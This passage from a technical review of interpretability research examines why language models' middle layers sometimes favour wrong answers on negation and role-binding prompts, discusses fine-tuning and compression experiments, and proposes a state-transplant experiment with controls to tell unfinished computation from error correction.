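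The results show that the model needs its late layers more on high-dip questions, but not whether those layers finish a calculation or repair a mistake. Weakening them would flip the same answers in either case.

One accidental result suggests that the late layers finish an incomplete answer rather than correct a wrong one. Deng built four versions of the role task, intending each to be more complex than the last. In Llama, low-rank compression of the late layers flipped 62% of answers with one relation, 64% with an added distraction and 90% with two relations. The fourth version was meant to put the relation far from the question, but only 14% of answers flipped. Deng noticed that these prompts restated the relation near the question, and discarded the version as flawed. A nearby copy would help if the late layers were still bringing the relation to the answer position, whereas it isn't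 obvious why it would help so much if they were repairing mistakes. The prompts may also have been easier for other reasons, so this is only a hint.

### Training the dip away

Deng next asked whether a model could learn to avoid the dip. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune models on the minimal pairs in two ways. The ordinary way rewards only the right final answer. The other adds a penalty whenever the logit lens shows a preference for the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the depth. Because the penalty works through the lens, Deng measured the result with transplants:

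| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% and 70% in the two Qwen models, while ordinary fine-tuning made it up to 2.8 times as large. Both methods brought final accuracy to 99.6% or more on test questions with unfamiliar wording, so the difference in the dip wasn't visible in the final answers.

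The penalty also made Qwen2.5-7B more robust to low-rank compression of its middle layers. After compression, accuracy was 69.6% without fine-tuning, 87.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 94.3% with the penalty. These are averages over three training runs, and the penalty's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant in two of them.

Deng suggests that developers could track the dip during training to predict how well a model will withstand compression, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across five ways of training the smallest of these models, the final dips were 0.66, 0.56, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, and accuracy after compression was 88.7%, 85.0%, 90.0%, 97.5% and 97.5%, respectively. Deng describes the relation as monotonic, but the model with the largest dip was more accurate after compression than the one with the second largest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training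 only the last quarter of the layers gave better accuracy after compression than the penalty did in the same comparison (96.3% against 92.5%).

In another experiment, Deng trained models to give the opposite of the right answer. Both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B learned this perfectly within 150 training steps, but apparently in different ways. In Qwen, the old preference stayed in the middle layers, with a dip of 1.13 relative to the new answers, and the model settled on its answer 64% of the way through its layers instead of 52%. Deng calls this a late patch over an intact preference. Llama settled slightly earlier than before, at 41% instead of 44%, as if training had rewritten the preference in the middle layers. Qwen's result is the best evidence in the study that late layers can overturn an answer reached in earlier layers. But the late layers had to reverse every answer in this experiment,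 so they could do it by a fixed rule, without detecting any error.

All of this comes from a single author. The core evidence comes from two kinds of task, both scored on one-token answers. Each result comes from a single run, except for the compression test, which used three training runs. Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet.

### Why the middle state may be unfinished

Another possible explanation for the wrong-dip is that the model hasn't finished its calculation. To complete "The switch is not on, so it is", a model has to represent "on", take account of "not", and produce "off". If the lens is applied to the state before the second step, it will give "on", which is scored as wrong even though the calculation requires it at that point.

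Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland. The logit lens gave "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19, because the layer 19 MLP had added a vector that turned the country into its capital. They then gave the model a meaningless repeated string of words that led it to predict "China" next, and used the saved vector in place of the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23. The vector promoted "Beijing". Over all the countries they tried, it raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. Since the same vector promotes the capitals of other countries, "Poland" at layer 18 was an unfinished answer rather than a mistaken belief about Poland's capital.

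Negation seems to follow a similar order. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared plain statements about which country a city is in with negated versions. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements was the opposite of the direction for negated ones. In deeper layers, the two directions became perpendicular and eventually aligned. One interpretation in the paper is that early layers represent whether the city and country go together, and only later layers compute whether the statement is true. A matching city and country make a plain statement true but a negated one false.

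In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found the same reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probe classified nearly all the negated statements backwards, but by the middle layers it classified them correctly. The probe failed in the early layers because they represented the association between the two places but had not yet applied the "not".

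Most of these layers come before layer 8 of 32 (25% of the depth), where Deng's search for the dip begins. The early finish may be why Llama's dip on negation almost vanished with transplants. But the probe was applied at the full stop ending a statement, while Deng measured at the position where the model answers, so the two depths need not match. The depth also differs between models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) places the strongest causal effect of negation around layers 4 and 5. The negation features in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) come from layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B and layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B.

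### From "not" to the answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced the steps in more detail, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the following sequence:

1. By about layer 4, attention has brought information about "not" to the phrase that it negates.
2. Around layer 14, attention brings a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last position. For "not gas", for example, it promotes "solid".
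3. Between roughly layers 17 and 25, MLP parts promote answers that fit the negated phrase.

They also looked for a mechanism closer to correction, in which the model promotes "gas" and then suppresses it. To compare the two mechanisms, they used another language model to label the words that attention promoted and suppressed. The promoted words included some related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and the suppressed words included some related to the original phrase in over 30%. Both mechanisms exist, but the model mostly builds the negated meaning instead of removing the original one.

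But the same study also found real mistakes in the later layers. Around layer 17, some attention heads push the model towards the answer that would be right without the "not". The six models tested got 92–97% of the plain prompts right but only 45–58% of the negated ones. When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention from bringing in information at a certain layer and all later ones, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, which makes the gain look larger, but 17 points is hard to explain by that choice alone.

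So a wrong-dip could have two causes in the same model. Before layer 14, the readout can be wrong because the negated meaning hasn't yet reached the answer position. Around layer 17, attention writes something misleading, and the MLPs that follow have to outweigh it. Both fall within Deng's range of 25–90% of the depth. Even in the second case, the MLPs may not be correcting anything, because they might promote "solid" just as strongly with the misleading heads turned off.

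### What an unfinished state should look like

The unfinished-answer explanation predicts a wrong-dip for only some kinds of pair. With the pair "The switch is on, so it is" and "The switch is not on, so it is", a model that hadn't yet applied "not" would have the same margin on both prompts, so the difference would be 0, not negative. In the pair at the start of this section, both prompts contain "not" and the other word changes, so ignoring the "not" gives the wrong answer both times and produces a wrong-dip. If Deng's dips come only from pairs of this second type, the unfinished-answer explanation is enough. A dip in pairs that differ only in the "not" would need something more. Separate results for the two types would show whether such dips occur.

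Role binding raises the same problem, as in the prompts "Anna paid Ben. The one who paid is" and "Ben paid Anna. The one who paid is". If a model had registered the two names and the payment, but not who paid whom, it would have the same content for both prompts and the difference would again be 0. To produce a negative difference, it must favour the wrong name each time, which it could do with a simple rule such as favouring the name it read last. That would fit the account of Gupta and colleagues, in which early layers make statistical guesses because they lack context. The dips on role binding are the largest in Deng's study, so the middle layers probably hold more than an incomplete set of facts. They seem to hold a provisional guess, and it matters whether later layers cancel that guess because it is wrong or simply add stronger evidence.

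The right roles may also be present during a dip in a form that doesn't translate into words. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked for roles such as who treated whom in three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. They separated the part of each state that the J-lens can express as words from the rest. Three-quarters of the way through the network, at the end of the sentence, a linear probe gave these results:

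| Probe reads | Accuracy in the three models |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 98–99% |
| The state without the part expressible as words | 95–98% |
| Only the part expressible as words | 57–59% |
| A random part of the same size | 59–64% |

Guessing would score 50%. Almost all the recoverable information about roles was therefore outside the part of the state that a word-based readout uses. A lens could show a wrong or arbitrary name even though the state contains the right assignment. But the probe hadn't learned a general code for roles. When the researchers trained it on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it on another pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%. The probe may have relied on details of particular word pairs.

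An ordinary probe can also miss information that the model holds. In tests for hidden intermediate values in a Qwen model, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a score of 0.19 for the best probe and 0.91 for a method that compares minimal pairs. So even if a probe failed to find the right answer in the middle layers, that wouldn't prove that the model lacks it.

### Do Deng's results exclude an unfinished answer?

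Nothing in the study seems to show whether the model holds a wrong answer or an unfinished one during a dip. The transplants show that the dip isn't only an artefact of the logit lens. But a state that holds "on" would yield "on" in a second run with a neutral prompt whether "on" was the model's wrong answer or the model hadn't yet applied "not".

Even if a model trained with the penalty reaches the same accuracy without a wrong-dip, it may still pass through the wrong answer, because the explanation doesn't require that step to happen in the middle layers. Under the logit lens, Qwen2.5-1.5B settled on its answer 23% of the way through the network with the penalty, compared with 48% without it. The model may have learned to apply "not" sooner. This would also explain why damage to its middle layers affected it less, because it had less left to do there.

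In Deng's interpretation, the model assembles the right answer across its layers, which suggests an unfinished answer during a dip, and its late layers can make only limited corrections, which suggests a wrong one. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

Experiments on post-training show how an unfinished middle state can cause a wrong final answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked base models whether negated statements about geography were true. Two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" almost every time. In OLMo 2, the scores for "True" and "False" separated true statements from false ones only weakly, and in Apertus they tended to lean more towards "True" when the statement was false. Yet in both models, a linear probe two-thirds of the way through the layers separated true from false perfectly. After fine-tuning on example dialogues,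 the answer scores did so perfectly in Apertus and almost perfectly in OLMo 2.

To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. In OLMo 2, copying only the states at the words of the statement, after layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement. The later layers, which were still those of the base model, could use a properly negated statement when they received one, so the problem lay mainly in what reached them. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement's words never produced more than 23%, while copying the states after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. Training can therefore put the step that applies "not" at different positions, which may help explain why wrong-dips differ between model families. However, neither base model corrected its wrong answers without the copied states, so the experiment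 can't show how late layers behave in models that do.

### Transplanting a right-answer state

A different transplant could separate the two explanations. Deng's transplants take a state out of the dip to see what it contains. This one would put a right-answer state into the dip, to see whether the late layers still do their work. It could run as follows:

1. Choose prompts that the model gets right after a clear wrong-dip, and find the layer m where the dip is deepest.
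2. At that layer, replace the state at the answer position with one from another prompt that already favours the right answer. For "The switch is not on, so it is", the new state could come from "The switch is off, so it is".
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far they push towards the right answer.

The push is the part of the final margin that the later layers write directly:

late push = (W_right − W_wrong) · ( c(m+1) + … + c(n−1) )

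W_right and W_wrong are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two answers, and the researcher holds the final normalisation at its value in the normal run. With invented numbers, the possible outcomes are:

| | Margin for the right answer in the middle | Late push | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | −0.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Transplant, late layers carry out a stage | +1.5 | +3.5 | +5.0 |
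| Transplant, late layers correct errors | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

If the late layers fetch the negated meaning from other positions regardless of what the answer position holds, they should shift the answer as much as before. If they respond to an error, they should stop shifting it, because the error is gone.

A third possible outcome is that a late layer might apply "not" to whatever is in the state, as the vector from GPT2-Medium turns any country into its capital. It would then turn the transplanted "off" back into "on", and the push would be negative. This would be strong evidence for a stage, since a layer that corrects errors shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. But a mixture of this outcome and the first could average out to no push, which would look like correction.

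The reverse transplant avoids this problem. The researcher would take a state that favours "on" and put it into "The switch is off, so it is". This prompt contains no "not", so no layer has a negation to apply. If the late layers push towards "off" harder than they normally do on this prompt, they are responding to the wrong content in the transplanted state.

### The controls it would need

The first danger is that a state transplanted from another prompt disrupts the model, whatever answer it contains. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's reasoning by blending in states from correct solutions. When the blend was half original and half new, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model dropped to 0% because the new states didn't fit the computation around them. Similar damage could cause a drop in the late push. To check for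 it, a researcher can also transplant states from other prompts that favour the same wrong answer as the original. If transplanting does no damage in itself, the push should stay about the same.

The transplant must also match the original in strength, as an experiment by Dawlah and colleagues shows. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, they pushed a state along the direction for a person's role, and their score for role binding changed by −0.18. An equally large push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence changed the score by −0.22. Without the second measurement, the first would have looked like an effect on roles. Their attempt to swap one person for another barely changed the model's answers, so they can't rule out that all their edits were too weak. A transplant needs a similar check that it has changed what the middle state favours.

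Another control tests for damping. The scaling experiment by Patrawala and colleagues suggests that later layers may oppose any strong signal, right or wrong, so a strong right-answer state could reduce the late push through damping alone. To rule this out, the researcher would shift the middle margin by equal amounts towards the right answer and towards the wrong one. Damping should change the push by about the same amount each time, while correction should change it mainly when the shift is towards the wrong answer.

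Testing the method on a component that is known to respond to content would also help. The attention head in *Copy Suppression* (2023) is a good candidate, because suppressing words that the model is about to repeat explains 76.9% of its behaviour on web text. If a researcher transplants a state that no longer predicts the repeated word, the head should suppress that word less. If the method can't detect this change, it wouldn't detect correction elsewhere either.

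The depth of the transplant also matters. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, moving a state towards the right answer had almost no effect before the layer of the jump. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the opposite pattern for vectors that specify which task a model should perform: they work in early and middle layers and have almost no effect late in the network. A transplant may fade if it is made too early, or miss the layers that would have used it if it is made too late, so the researcher would have to repeat the test at several depths.

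### Experiments that come close

The nearest published experiment, in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), copied the state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's score came back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In both LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, no layer or group of layers stood out as the place where the right answer could be restored. The paper leaves a third model out of this conclusion because the patching code for that model had not passed validation. The result makes it less likely that a single layer determines whether the answer is right. But the experiment measured only the final score, so it can't separate what the copied state contributed from what the later layers added.

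Merullo and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They showed that a late update works on whatever country the state contains, as a stage should. But they inserted the update themselves, so their result shows only what the vector does once it is in the state. The proposed transplant would test whether the layer still writes that vector when the state already holds the capital.
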